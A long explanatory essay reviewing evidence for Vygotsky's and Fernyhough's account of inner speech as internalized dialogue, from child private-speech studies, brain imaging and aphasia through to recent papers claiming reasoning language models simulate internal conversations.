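These people often experience their inner speech as a conversation, as Fernyhough would expect. They seldom experience it as condensed, which fits poorly with a model that makes condensed speech the default. One of the statements gives the example of thinking just "shops" instead of "I need to go to the shops". Most people apparently don't notice themselves doing this very often, and it may be that they rarely do. But a full sentence is also easier to notice and remember than a fragment, so a questionnaire would undercount condensed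 speech even if the model were correct.

People who scored higher on dialogue scored slightly lower on condensation (a correlation of −0.23 in the larger sample). This is consistent with the model, because the turns of a conversation belong to expanded inner speech. The statements on dialogue describe going back and forth, or asking and answering one's own questions. None describes two perspectives held at once without turns, so the questionnaire can't show whether condensed thinking is dialogic.

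Both samples were also unusual. Three quarters of the first were women, many of them presumably keen readers, and 85% of the second were women, with an average age of 20. More generally, Fernyhough and Borghi acknowledge in *Inner speech as language process and cognitive tool* that people's answers may reflect the kind of mind they think they have.

### Experiments on condensation

Some researchers have tried to detect condensation without asking people to describe their inner speech in general. *The ConDialInt Model* describes experiments in which Oppenheim and Dell had participants recite tongue-twisters silently and report their slips. The slips more often produced real words ("reef" becoming "leaf") than non-words ("wreath" becoming "leath"), as they do in speech aloud. People speaking aloud also tend to confuse sounds that the mouth makes in similar ways, but the silent slips didn't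 have this pattern. The participants seem to have chosen the sounds of their inner words without fully planning how to pronounce them. Corley and colleagues later did find the missing pattern in silent recitation, so the matter is unsettled.

Fernyhough and Borghi cite a reading study that points toward a more abstract inner speech. How fast adults read aloud depended on how fast they could articulate, while their silent reading speed was more closely related to their vocabulary and conceptual knowledge. This evidence is indirect because it assumes that silent readers use inner speech.

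In both cases the participants had the words in front of them, and the question was how much of the sound remained. This did not test predicativity, because people who are given a text cannot leave out its topic.

### Inner speech at random moments

In Descriptive Experience Sampling, a device beeps at random moments during a person's day. The participant jots down what she was experiencing just before the beep, and an interviewer later goes through the notes with her in detail. Participants also receive training in separating what they experienced from what they assume they must have experienced. They don't have to make general judgments about their own minds, and the results have sometimes contradicted those of the questionnaires.

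Condensation is one of the difficulties. Fernyhough and Borghi write that such studies have "not always provided strong support" for it, which carries some weight because Fernyhough is conceding this about his own model. If people use condensed speech by default, it should turn up often when researchers sample ordinary moments.

His side has two possible answers. One is that the interviews may shape what participants report. A participant pressed to say exactly what words were present might expand a fragment into a sentence. The other concerns what the method's users call unsymbolized thinking, in which a person has a definite thought but no words or images for it. The philosophers Vicente and Martínez-Manrique regard this as the most condensed form of inner speech, at the far end of a continuum with the expanded forms. If they are right, the samples do contain condensed inner speech, but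 under a different label.

The second answer preserves the default but makes it hard to say what evidence would count against the model. If a thought without words counts as condensed speech, then almost any thought could. Defenders would need independent evidence that the wordless thought began as speech, for instance that people who had practiced a problem aloud went through shorter and shorter versions before they reached the wordless one.

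Research on marathon and half-marathon runners provides some indirect support for re-expansion. Fernyhough and Borghi describe how the runners' self-talk became shorter and more repetitive under low pressure and more emotionally charged under high pressure. This is roughly what Fernyhough's model predicts, although "self-talk" in sports research includes speech aloud as well as silent speech, and repetitive speech is not necessarily condensed.

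### Brain imaging

Most imaging studies of inner speech have asked participants to repeat a word or a sentence silently. In *The brain's conversation with itself*, Alderson-Day, Weis and colleagues (2015) aimed for something closer to an inner conversation. They scanned 21 people using functional MRI, which measures brain activity through changes in blood oxygen, and excluded two who had moved too much. For each scene, participants read a description and then produced inner speech for 45 seconds. Five scenes called for a conversation, and five similar ones called for a single speaker. For example, participants imagined talking to a relative on the phone in one scene and leaving the relative a voicemail in another.

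The conversations produced more activity in several regions on both sides of the brain. These included the superior temporal gyrus, a ridge along the top of the temporal lobe that is important for hearing and speech, and the precuneus, toward the back of the brain near the midline. No region was more active for the single speaker. The extra activity on the right side was in an area that earlier research had linked more to spatial processing than to hearing voices, so the researchers doubted that inner dialogue is just a monologue with another voice added.

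They suspected that participants were also working out what the other person would think. To check, they gave the same people cartoon stories, some of which they could complete only by understanding what a character intended, such as asking by a gesture whether a seat was free. Psychologists call this ability theory of mind. The brain activity specific to these stories overlapped with the activity specific to inner conversations in one place, at the back of the right superior temporal gyrus. The overlap was about 0.4 cubic centimeters (15 voxels), near an area that researchers have repeatedly linked to understanding other people's beliefs. One would expect such an overlap if inner dialogue grew out of social life, but it is small, and it comes from 19 people.

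Researchers can't directly observe whether a person in a scanner is using inner speech, so they had another 20 people do the task in a mock scanner and rate what they had experienced. Participants reported inner speech to about the same extent in both kinds of scene (71% and 73%). When they had to repeat the days of the week aloud at the same time, their average rating for inner speech fell from 72% to 32%, while visual imagery stayed the same, which suggests that the task depends on inner speech. In the conversation scenes they rated other people's voices as more vivid (44% against 19%) and reported more switches of voice, role or perspective. But they averaged only 1.65 switches in 45 seconds, so these conversations had few turns.

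Holding a conversation requires more voices and more changes of perspective than a monologue does. Alderson-Day and colleagues tried to separate the two with a task in which participants imagined something, such as a train, from the outside and then from the inside, but it produced no measurable difference from imagining a single view. *The ConDialInt Model* mainly criticizes their design for using one voice in one condition and several in the other, which prevents the comparison from isolating the shift of perspective.

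The Grenoble and Lyon researchers varied voice and perspective separately in their imaging study. When participants spoke inwardly in the voice of an avatar instead of their own, the right-hemisphere counterparts of the usual speech regions became active. When they switched from a first-person to a third-person perspective, the precuneus and parietal lobules became active. The precuneus had also been more active during the inner conversations in the Durham study, so some of the activity there may well have come from changing perspective rather than from imagining another voice.

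The same researchers compared deliberate inner speech with inner speech during mind wandering. The mind-wandering speech came with more activity in the inferior frontal regions on both sides of the brain and less in the left temporal regions, which process the sounds of words. They took this as a sign of condensation, since participants also described this speech as fleeting. They made this interpretation after the fact, and they say they addressed condensation only informally.

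Participants in both imaging studies produced their inner speech on instruction, except during the episodes of mind wandering. Fernyhough and Borghi warn that inner speech produced on request may be quite different from natural inner speech. The Durham conversations were also dialogal, not only dialogic, because they involved an imagined second person. Neither study focused on the situation that matters most to Fernyhough, where a person silently thinks over a problem of her own and may or may not be taking two sides.

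### A prediction about hallucinated voices

The "alien voices" in the title of Fernyhough's 2004 paper are those that people with psychosis sometimes hear. A common explanation is that these people produce inner speech but don't recognize it as their own. That doesn't make clear why the voice sounds like somebody else. The resemblance is less surprising if inner speech is full of other people's perspectives from the start. Fernyhough suggested that the voices might occur when something disrupts the process by which condensed inner dialogue expands into a fuller one.

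Langdon and colleagues tested the idea in 2009. According to de Sousa and colleagues, the patients who heard voices reported slightly less dialogue in their inner speech than healthy people did, but neither this nor any other difference between the groups was statistically significant. De Sousa and colleagues, who included Fernyhough, then gave the original questionnaire to 80 patients with psychotic disorders and 30 people without them. They expected the patients to report less dialogic inner speech but again found no difference. The patients scored higher on condensed inner speech and on the presence of other people's voices.

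Patients with more severe hallucinations also reported more of other people's voices in their inner speech (a correlation of 0.47 after controlling for delusions). This seems to support a link between inner speech and hallucination, but one of the statements used to measure those voices is about hearing other people's actual voices in one's head. A patient who hallucinates voices would have good reason to agree with it, whatever her inner speech was like.

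These results weaken Fernyhough's explanation of hallucinations more than his account of ordinary thinking. He had proposed a disturbance at particular moments, which a questionnaire about a person's usual inner speech could easily miss. Even so, none of these studies found the difference in dialogue that the researchers were looking for.

### Whether one person can hold a dialogue

Daniel Gregory, whose critique of Vygotsky came later, reviewed the theory and the arguments for it in *Is inner speech dialogic?* (2017) and argued against it. He has since given up the view, which he once defended, that inner speech is actual speech. If inner speech is only imagined speech, an inner dialogue would be an imagined conversation. It could still have two sides, as a novelist's dialogue does, but the thinker wouldn't literally be talking with anyone, even herself.

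Fernyhough and Borghi hold that spontaneous inner speech is something people do with language, and that merely imagining oneself speaking is a different and less useful activity. Any theory of talking to oneself has to explain why people do it, since they usually speak to tell somebody something and cannot tell themselves what they already know. Fernyhough and Borghi answer that people also use language to direct behavior, including their own.

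This explains why people might talk to themselves, but not why the talk should be a dialogue. The man at the pond could tell himself "Check the edge" as a plain order, from a single point of view. Fernyhough's theory also requires that the speaker can take up a perspective that conflicts with the one he started with. He can do this without learning anything new. The man knew all along that the ice had held on Tuesday and that the weather had turned warmer, but when he was late he was inclined to think only of Tuesday. Asking about the edge, as his grandfather used to, made him consider the warmer weather too.

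## What studies of children and adults support

Researchers have mostly tested Vygotsky's account, and Fernyhough's version of it, in parts. They have recorded when children and adults talk to themselves, checked whether pupils who learn to argue together also reason better alone, and examined how people think when they can't use words.

### Private speech from age four to seventeen

In *Private Speech*, Kohlberg, Yaeger and Hjertholm (1968) tested Piaget's account against Vygotsky's with 28 children aged four to seven. Students followed each child for two hours over two mornings at preschool or school and wrote down what the child said and did. Private speech made up 32% of the four-year-olds' talk and 11% of the six-year-olds'.

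Both theories predict a decline like this, so the researchers also compared children of the same age. Half of each age group had an average IQ of 129, and the other half an average of 104. Piaget's theory predicts that the brighter children, being more mature, should talk to themselves less at both ages. Vygotsky's theory predicts that self-talk rises and then falls, and that brighter children go through this earlier, so they should talk to themselves more at four and less at six. At four the two groups hardly differed (32% and 31%). At six the brighter children talked to themselves much less than the others (5% against 18%).

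The result at six fits both theories, and the result at four fits neither. Kohlberg and colleagues thought the pattern was closer to Vygotsky's, and they drew the same conclusion from the whole paper, which includes three more studies. But this comparison can't settle much, because each group had only seven children. The paper also reports stronger evidence against Piaget. Children who talked a lot to others also talked a lot to themselves (a correlation of 0.68), though some of this must be because some children talk more than others. Popular children also used a slightly larger share of private speech than unpopular ones. If children talked to themselves because they couldn't take other people into account, as Piaget thought, we would expect those who did it more to be less popular.

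A much larger study followed in 2003. Winsler, in *Still Talking to Ourselves after All These Years*, describes how he and Naglieri gave the same planning task to 2,156 children and adolescents aged 5 to 17. Observers noted who talked aloud or muttered, and the children reported whether they had talked to themselves silently. The percentages are the shares who did so at least once:

| Kind of speech | Five-year-olds | Oldest groups |
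|---|---|---|
| Aloud | 43% | 10% |
| Whispering or muttering | 13% | about 11% |
| Silent, by their own report | 4% | about 30% |

Whispering and muttering peaked in between, at 28% of nine-year-olds. Children would have no obvious reason to pass through a stage of muttering if better conversation simply replaced private speech, as Piaget supposed.

The figures for silent speech are less reliable. Alderson-Day and Fernyhough note that preschool children show little understanding of their own stream of thought, so some five-year-olds may use inner speech without noticing it. Winsler reports that about 60% of the children used some kind of speech at every age, but the figures for the oldest groups add up to only about half, so the total may have fallen a little with age.

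Winsler and Naglieri compared different children at each age, so they couldn't show that any one child's speech went quiet. Winsler and other colleagues observed the same children twice, six months apart, as they built with Lego and did an attention task. Between the ages of about three and a half and four and a half, the children's private speech became more relevant to the task and was more often whispered or muttered. By 55 months, about 60% of it was partly internalized in this way.

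The children's remarks to themselves also contained fewer words as they grew older. This only partly supports predicativity, because a falling word count doesn't show which words they dropped.

The timetable also depends on the task. *Reconsidering intrapersonal communication through an interdisciplinary lens* (2025), a review, describes a recent study in which children aged five to seven did three tasks. How often they talked to themselves changed with age on a test of selective attention, but not on a memory test or a planning puzzle. Averages over many children and tasks support the general course of development Vygotsky described better than they support any particular age for its stages.

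### Adults who talk to themselves

Vygotsky expected private speech to become inaudible in the early school years, but adults still use it. *Experimental studies of the forms and functions of private speech in young adults*, a University of Waterloo thesis, reports two experiments in which every participant talked to themselves. In other studies that Winsler reviews, 98% to 100% of adolescents and adults did so while folding paper, taking an exam or entering data. In one group of studies, half to two thirds of the adults later denied having talked to themselves.

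The thesis suggests that children may talk to themselves less as they grow up because they learn that people disapprove of it, and not because the speech has become internal, which is how the childhood figures are usually interpreted. One study gives some support to this explanation. Adolescents in it talked to themselves more when another person nearby was also muttering over his work than when they were alone.

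When four- and five-year-olds repeat a task, they talk aloud less as they get better at it, and they whisper or mutter more of what they say. Adults do the same. Social pressure can't easily explain this change, because disapproval of talking to oneself is presumably as strong at the start of the session as at the end. The change probably has to do with the speaker's growing skill, which also fits Fernyhough's idea that adults go back to speaking aloud when a problem is hard.

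If people can go back to speaking aloud after developing inner speech, private speech is less useful as evidence about development. An adult who mutters over a tax form already has inner speech, so her muttering can't be a step toward it. Fernyhough and Fradley point out in *Private Speech on an Executive Task* that a child who talks aloud during a hard problem may also have internalized her speech earlier and temporarily brought it back out. A researcher can't tell from a recording of one session whether she has done this or has not yet internalized her speech.

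Schooling, like age, may affect how people talk to themselves. Winsler describes Spanish researchers who gave sorting tasks to middle-aged adults at an education center, some of whom couldn't read. Those with more education and literacy talked to themselves less, and their private speech was more often whispered or muttered. Some of the change with age seen in studies of children may therefore come from learning to read and write. This would fit Vygotsky's view that people develop by taking over their culture's tools.

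### Whether the talk helps

Fernyhough and Fradley gave 46 children aged five and six a puzzle called the Tower of London, which has three pegs of different heights and three colored balls. The child moves one ball at a time to match a model, and the puzzles in the study needed two to five moves. Each child did four puzzles in one session and four more a week later. The experimenter sat nearby and told the children they could talk aloud if they liked.

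Vygotsky expected private speech to increase with difficulty. Later researchers argued that it should instead peak on problems a child can only just manage, because easy problems don't require it and it doesn't help with very hard ones. Fernyhough and Fradley found such a peak at medium difficulty. On the two-move puzzles, children most often worked in silence and succeeded. With three or four moves, they most often talked about the task and succeeded, and with five moves they most often talked about it and failed.

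It is less clear that the children were talking to solve the puzzles. Their talk to the experimenter rose and fell in the same way, so the peak wasn't unique to private speech. Every child also received the puzzles from easiest to hardest, and some may have been tired or bored by the last one.

The children who talked to themselves about the task performed better on it that day. Those who did so aloud finished faster, and those who whispered or muttered solved more of the difficult puzzles in the fewest possible moves. Both results controlled for the children's age and how much they talked to the experimenter. But private speech in the first session did not predict performance a week later, although some earlier studies had found delayed benefits. Private speech was also not significantly linked to performance at any single level of difficulty.

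*Roles of Private and Inner Speech in Planning* explains why such correlations are a poor guide. A hard problem makes a child more likely to talk and more likely to fail, so the talk can look useless or even harmful when it is helping. Talk can also look helpful when it isn't. In an earlier study by Klein, children who finished a puzzle had made over twice as many relevant remarks as those who didn't, but Kohlberg and colleagues observe that the children who were more interested in the puzzle might have been more likely both to talk about it and to finish it.

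Experiments that change how much children talk avoid this problem. Kohlberg and colleagues describe a memory experiment by Keeney and others in which some young children rehearsed by naming what they had to remember, and recalled more than children who didn't rehearse. After brief training, most of the children who hadn't rehearsed began to, and their scores nearly matched the others'. When the researchers tested them again later, however, they had stopped rehearsing. The experiment is good evidence that naming helped, but it also suggests that instruction alone doesn't lead children to use the technique on their own.

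Adults are harder to test this way because a person told to keep quiet can still talk silently. *Private Speech Amount Predicts Memory Performance* (2023) raises this problem with studies that found no benefit from talking aloud. If silent talk works just as well, the two groups would perform equally well even though both were relying on words.

### From arguing together to reasoning alone

There is less evidence on the social origin of private speech than on what happens once a child talks to herself. Alderson-Day and Fernyhough describe a study in which three- and four-year-olds sorted objects with or without another person in the room. The children commented aloud much more when someone was there, but made just as many incomplete or mumbled comments either way. This supports Vygotsky's observation that private speech depends on an audience, and the study is better documented than his.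 But Alderson-Day and Fernyhough acknowledge that the result also fits Piaget's view of private speech as a failed attempt to communicate.

Another way to look for a social origin of private speech is to compare parents. *The relationship between maternal parenting style and self-regulatory private speech content use* reports on 66 preschoolers doing a construction task. Children whose mothers described their own parenting as authoritative, meaning warm but firm, produced more planning and self-encouraging talk. Parenting style was not linked to other kinds of private speech. Vygotsky's theory predicts something like this, but parents and children share more than conversation, and a child who plans well may be easier to treat warmly.

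Classroom experiments test the theory's central prediction more directly, because the researchers decide which children learn to argue. In *Children's Talk and the Development of Reasoning in the Classroom*, Mercer, Wegerif and Dawes (1999) worked with teachers who gave British children aged nine and ten lessons in what the researchers call exploratory talk, in which children share what they know, give reasons, challenge one another and try to agree before they act. Before and after the lessons, the children took Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test that involves finding the missing piece of a visual pattern. They solved some of the puzzles in small groups and some alone.

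The children who had the lessons improved more at solving puzzles, both in groups and alone, than children in matched classes that did not have them. The individual result is the more important one for Vygotsky's account, because the children solved more puzzles than before with nobody there to ask for a reason or raise an objection.

Pupils in the matched classes also grew a few months older, went to school and took the same test twice, so none of these can account for the extra improvement. But the appeal of a new program and the attention that came with it could still have had an effect. Some of the difference could also come from the teachers, because the researchers compared whole classes.

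In *Dialogic Argumentation as a Vehicle for Developing Young Adolescents' Thinking*, Kuhn and Crowell (2011) gave their comparison group a more demanding alternative. Over three years, American middle-school pupils debated social issues on computers, typing arguments back and forth with classmates who took the opposite side. The comparison pupils discussed issues as a whole class and got extensive practice writing essays. Afterwards, everyone wrote essays alone on topics new to them.

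The pupils who had debated wrote better arguments than those who had practiced essays, and they were more aware that evidence matters to an argument. Writing practice can't explain the advantage, because the comparison group had spent its time practicing the skill the researchers tested. Class discussion of social issues can't explain it either, since both groups had the chance to think about such issues. The most likely explanation is that pupils who have had to answer an opponent many times start to supply the opponent's side themselves.

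Even this doesn't isolate the effect of having an opponent, because a typed debate, unlike ordinary conversation, leaves a record that pupils can reread and think about. Pupils may also have learned a rule, such as "mention the other side", without having any inner dialogue as they wrote. Neither group of researchers measured inner speech, and their pupils, who were nine or older, had already been talking silently to themselves for years. These experiments support the claim that people can learn habits of argument with others and then use them alone, but not the larger claim that inner speech itself begins this way.

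### Blocking inner speech

A simple way to test whether inner speech helps with a task is to block it by having participants repeat a word or the days of the week aloud, as the Durham researchers did in their mock scanner. Psychologists call this articulatory suppression. Doing two things at once is distracting, so careful experiments also test a wordless distraction, such as tapping a foot. If repeating words hurts performance more than tapping does, the loss of inner speech is probably the cause.

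*Roles of Private and Inner Speech in Planning* used this method with the Tower of London. According to Alderson-Day and Fernyhough, repeating words, which prevents both private and inner speech, reduced the share of puzzles that children solved, while tapping did not. The drop was largest among children who had talked to themselves most when left undisturbed, but only when the experimenters told the children to plan ahead. This link is some of the best evidence that private speech and inner speech do the same job.

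Some mental tasks depend on words more than others. In another study of children, repeating words greatly reduced how much they could hold in mind while working on something else. The repetition had a moderate effect on switching between rules and little effect on selective attention.

Adults depend on inner speech most clearly when they have to keep track of what to do next. In one series of experiments, participants switched between different kinds of arithmetic. Switching always takes some extra time, and repeating words aloud increased the delay, whereas tapping didn't. The effect shrank when a cue on the screen told participants which operation to use. In a follow-up, the cue was either a full word such as "SHAPE" or just its first letter. Repeating words slowed the switch only when participants saw the single letter, apparently because they didn't need to say the word inwardly when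 it was in front of them.

Inner speech played a modest role here. It reminded people of an instruction they already had, and a label on the screen did just as well. Planning would be a better test of Vygotsky's larger claims, but the results for adults are inconsistent. One study found that adults needed more moves on a tower puzzle while repeating words, and another found no effect. A third, in which adults revised a complicated plan in a virtual building, also found no effect. Alderson-Day and Fernyhough suggest that such tasks are mainly spatial, and that children may use speech to solve them because their spatial memory is weaker.

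The method has a further limit if Fernyhough is right about condensed inner speech. Repeating "Monday, Tuesday" interferes with planning and producing speech sounds, so it might not disrupt a thought that has lost nearly all its sound and grammar. An experiment that finds no effect may therefore show only that the task didn't require expanded inner speech. Condensed inner speech would then be as hard to test with this method as it was with the questionnaires.

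### People who report little inner speech

Some adults say they rarely or never experience inner speech. Nedergaard and Lupyan (2024), in *Not Everybody Has an Inner Voice*, proposed the name anendophasia for its absence. They compared 46 people who reported little inner speech with 47 who reported a lot. The first group did worse at remembering lists of words and at judging whether the names of pictured objects rhymed. The groups did not differ in switching between tasks or in judgments that might depend on naming a category.

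The result for task switching is surprising because blocking inner speech hurts adults most clearly on such tasks. The two findings are compatible if people can keep track of a task in more than one way. Someone who normally reminds herself in words will be slower when she can't, but someone who never did so may have another method that repeating words doesn't disturb. On this reading, inner speech is useful, but adults can manage without it.

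That conclusion depends on whether the people in the first group really lacked inner speech. They were describing their own minds on a questionnaire, and some may use inner speech without noticing it, as many adults evidently talk aloud without noticing. A 2025 commentary by Lind questioned whether anyone lacks an inner voice, and present methods may not be able to identify such people. The poorer memory for words suggests that the reports reflect a real difference, but it doesn't show that the first group had no inner speech.

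### Reasoning after the loss of language

Some people with severe aphasia, the loss of language that can follow a stroke, can barely produce or understand a sentence, yet they can still do arithmetic, solve logic problems, work out causes and understand what other people believe. *Language Is Primarily a Tool for Communication Rather than Thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) uses these cases to argue that thought doesn't require language. Brain imaging of healthy adults also shows little activity in the regions that respond to language during most tasks of this kind. The paper adds that some people speak fluently but have serious difficulties with reasoning, so language isn't enough for thought either.

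Some people who have lost language can still solve reasoning problems, which is strong evidence against the view that people reason in language. The evidence also applies to inner speech, because a patient who has lost grammar as well as speech can't simply be thinking in sentences she is unable to pronounce.

A Vygotskian can reply that language may be necessary to build an ability but not to use it. The girl who learned to tie her shoes with a rhyme could lose all her language, including the rhyme, and still tie them. The patients had used language for decades before their injuries. Vygotsky claimed that learning to direct oneself with words reorganizes a child's attention, memory and reasoning, and we wouldn't expect a stroke decades later to undo that.

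Children can hold the sounds of words in mind, possibly from as early as 18 months, before they begin to talk to themselves, so some psychologists have argued that inner speech can't come from private speech. Alderson-Day and Fernyhough accept that private speech isn't necessary for having words in one's head, but they say Vygotsky's theory concerns how people come to use those words to direct themselves. They say the theory treats inner speech as a tool that improves abilities people already have.

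The reply is reasonable, but it weakens the theory considerably. If inner speech is only a temporary support, an adult's reasoning need not have any of the features of a conversation. The reply also makes the theory consistent with the evidence from aphasia without adding any evidence for it. To get such evidence, researchers would need to study people who developed their abilities without much language, such as deaf children whose hearing parents don't sign and who learn a sign language late. Even those cases would be difficult to interpret, because such children often miss out on teaching and company as well as language.

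### Which parts of the account hold up

The best-supported part of Vygotsky's account is how private speech changes. Studies of large samples, of the same children over time and of changes within a single session all show that people talk to themselves more quietly as they grow older or become more skilled. It is reasonable to infer that this speech turns into inner speech. The strongest evidence for this comes from experiments that prevent children from speaking, in which performance drops most among children who normally talk aloud.

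There is good evidence that inner speech helps people remember words and keep track of instructions, but only weak evidence that it helps adults with harder reasoning. Arguing with others does seem to improve how well people reason on their own, at least when they practice it in school for months or years. It is still unclear whether an inner dialogue causes that improvement.

Most of the evidence that language helps build abilities is correlational. *The Missing Half of Language Learning in Current Developmental Language Models* (2025) notes that preschoolers who talk to themselves more tend to gain vocabulary faster, but that researchers have not established which causes which. Fernyhough's addition to the theory has the least support. *The Interfunctional Relationship Between Theory of Mind and Private Speech* (Rivera Valdez and López Cortés, 2024), a study of 86 Mexican preschoolers,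 notes in its introduction that there is little direct research on his model. A direct test would require recording a child's arguments with particular people, then looking for the same questions and objections in what she says to herself months later.

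## The view that reasoning models repeat the path by developing inner dialogue

Researchers can save every word a language model writes at each stage of training, whereas a psychologist studying how inner dialogue develops would have to follow a child for months and guess at whatever she kept to herself. In January 2026, Kim and colleagues took advantage of this to argue that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 answer better because they have learned to simulate a conversation. A single model writes the whole conversation, in which several perspectives ask questions, disagree and settle their differences. Kim and colleagues call this a "society of thought".

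### From human groups to a single model

They reach an idea similar to Vygotsky's through the Russian literary theorist Mikhail Bakhtin and the American social theorists Charles Cooley and George Herbert Mead. They read all three as holding that human thought is an internalized conversation among several perspectives. Their reference list includes neither Vygotsky nor Fernyhough.

They also rely on *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), in which the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that reasoning evolved as a social ability. People use it to justify themselves to others and to judge what others tell them. A person thinking alone tends to reason badly because she looks for reasons to support what she already believes. In a group, other people's objections can correct this. *Social Reasoning in Machines* (2026), which applies this theory to debates among language models, quotes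 a remark that people reach a conclusion first and then find reasons for it.

Kim and colleagues apply the argument to reinforcement learning. If a model answers correctly more often when it raises an objection partway through its reasoning, rewarding correct answers will make objections more common, without anyone teaching the model to argue with itself.

This is closer to Mercier and Sperber's account than to Vygotsky's, because reinforcement learning selects what works. Mercier and Sperber explain how a species came to reason through that kind of selection, while Vygotsky explains how a child learns from people who can already reason. But a simulated group lacks one advantage of a real one, because all the voices in a reasoning trace come from the same parameters. *Social Reasoning in Machines* argues that a large enough group of ordinary agents could in theory match a single agent with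 perfect knowledge, but that presumably depends on the members knowing different things. A simulated objector can still bring up something that the first line of thought missed, as the man at the pond did when he asked himself about the edge of the ice.

Kim and colleagues also state the claim more strongly in one version of the paper than in another. In the abstract on Google's listing, they attribute better reasoning to the "systematic simulation" of interactions among several agents. In the fuller version of the paper, they describe an "implicit simulation" of interactions that are only "multi-agent-like". The weaker wording is easier to defend because it requires only that the text resemble a conversation.

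### A private mind made of social friction

Musat, Tolins and colleagues (2026), at Google DeepMind, build on Vygotsky in *Position*, which proposes a way to train models but reports no experiments of its own. They quote his rule that every function appears twice, and conclude that good reasoning comes from internalizing conversations with other agents. The important part of these conversations is what they call social friction, the disagreements and misunderstandings that partners must work through to reach a shared goal. An agent that has often had to defend its plans to a critic could later criticize its own plans.

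Musat and colleagues also claim that inner dialogue could help an agent learn. An agent that fails at a task often receives only a score, which doesn't explain what went wrong. If it could discuss the failure with itself, it could produce an explanation and learn from that too. They predict that such agents will need fewer attempts at tasks where rewards are rare. They would count it as evidence against their view if an agent that went straight from observation to action learned just as fast.

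Their third claim is that the quality of the dialogue limits the depth of the reasoning. An agent whose partners agree with everything will internalize a critic that agrees with everything. They therefore recommend training agents with partners that raise doubts and on text rich in repair, where people notice a misunderstanding and fix it. They cite research that found a repair about every 84 seconds in ordinary conversation. The classroom experiments fit this claim, since pupils who had practiced answering opponents later argued better alone.

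The two papers disagree about whether a partner is necessary. Musat and colleagues think an agent has to learn to interact before it can think well. They cite a study in which models trained to resolve disagreements with a partner gained up to 29% over solitary reasoning. Kim and colleagues think inner dialogue emerges when a model is rewarded for correct answers, even without a partner. If they are right, disagreement with others at most speeds up learning, at least for a model whose pretraining text already contains a lot of argument.

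### Counting the signs of conversation

Kim and colleagues had six models answer 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and instruction following, which gave 49,572 traces. The main comparisons pair DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, and QwQ-32B with Qwen-2.5-32B-IT. The models in each pair share a base model, but developers trained the second to follow instructions rather than to reason at length. In his newsletter Import AI (2026), Jack Clark wondered why researchers at Google had tested none of Google's own models.

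A Google model did act as the judge. Gemini-2.5-Pro read each trace and counted four "conversational behaviors". These were asking a question and then answering it, shifting to a different approach, conflict of perspectives (such as "Wait, that can't be right"), and reconciling conflicting views. To compare the models fairly, the researchers estimated this equation for each behavior:

$$Y_{ij} = \sum_m \beta_m \,\text{Model}_{m,ij} + \gamma \log(\text{Len}_{ij}) + \alpha + \mu_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

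Here $Y_{ij}$ is 1 if trace $j$ on problem $i$ shows the behavior more than once, and 0 otherwise. $\text{Len}_{ij}$ is the length of the trace in words, $\mu_i$ absorbs whatever is peculiar to the problem, and $\alpha$ and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ are a constant and an error term. The coefficient $\beta_m$ then gives the difference in probability between a reasoning model and its relative on the same problem, adjusted for length. In percentage points, the differences were:

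| Behavior | DeepSeek-R1 over DeepSeek-V3 | QwQ-32B over Qwen-2.5-32B-IT |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | +34.5 | +45.9 |
| Shift of perspective | +21.3 | +37.8 |
| Conflict of perspectives | +1.2 (not significant) | +29.3 |
| Reconciliation | +19.1 | +34.4 |

For DeepSeek-R1, the main text reports every row except conflict, which appears only in a supplementary table. The omission is awkward because disagreement is central to the idea of a society of thought. DeepSeek-R1 did average 3.19 conflicts per trace against 1.50 for DeepSeek-V3, but its traces also tend to be longer. *a closer look at the societies of thought paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces the researchers' own summary, which puts the behaviors at "hundreds to thousands of percent higher" than in ordinary chains of thought. Raw counts can produce such figures because a longer trace contains more of almost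 everything.

The researchers also used a scheme that the social psychologist Robert Bales devised in 1950 to describe small groups. It sorts remarks into roles such as asking for information, giving an opinion, agreeing and disagreeing. DeepSeek-R1 asked for information 2.67 times per trace and DeepSeek-V3 about once in a hundred traces, the sharpest contrast in the study. But the DeepSeek-V3 figure is hard to reconcile with the first set of counts, in which the model averaged about three question-and-answer sequences per trace. Gemini seems to have counted many passages as question-and-answer sequences even though they contained no question.

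Conversational behavior was more common on difficult problems. DeepSeek-R1 averaged about six conflicts per trace on graduate-level science questions and about one for every two traces on simple true-or-false expressions. This resembles re-expansion, the return to fuller inner speech under difficulty. But the averages aren't adjusted for trace length, and they don't follow difficulty closely. The logic puzzles that Gemini rated easiest produced 3.12 conflicts per trace, nearly as many as competition problems in probability.

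The researchers then estimated how much of the reasoning models' 0.26 advantage in accuracy came from these behaviors. They attribute 0.07 to social behaviors directly and 0.01 to those behaviors helping strategies such as checking. Nothing they measured explains another 0.06. By their definition, these three figures should add up to 0.26, but they add up to only 0.14. The method also assumes that the behaviors cause the correct answers, but a model that is better at a problem might just produce more of the behaviors.

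Gemini's counts agreed well with those of another model, GPT-5.2, and reasonably well with a human rater's (from 0.63 for question and answer to 0.86 for conflict, where 1 is perfect agreement). So the raters largely recognized the same passages, but their agreement doesn't show that the passages are dialogue. A bookkeeper who says "Wait, that can't be right" over a column of figures has corrected herself without taking anyone else's point of view. Fernyhough allows that a single speaker's thinking can be dialogic, but even his definition requires a second perspective, which noticing a wrong total doesn't supply.

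### How many voices

Gemini also estimated how many perspectives each trace contained. It answered a ten-item personality questionnaire for each one and described its expertise. It found five in DeepSeek-R1's trace on an organic chemistry problem, including a "Critical Verifier", and seven in another trace, on rewriting the sentence "I flung my hatred into the burning fire." It found one in each of DeepSeek-V3's traces on the same two tasks.

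Across all the problems, the perspectives in the reasoning models' traces differed more from one another in agreeableness, neuroticism, extraversion and openness, and less in conscientiousness, than those in their relatives' traces. Kim and colleagues point out a similar pattern in research on human teams, which do better when members vary in extraversion and neuroticism and worse when they vary in conscientiousness.

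To check the judge, the researchers gave it 1,196 transcripts of public debates with the speakers' names removed. Its estimates of the number of speakers correlated strongly with the true numbers (0.86). It assigned 82% of the words to the right person in debates with two speakers and 69% in debates with four. But every debate had at least two speakers, so the test couldn't show how many voices the judge would count in one person thinking aloud.

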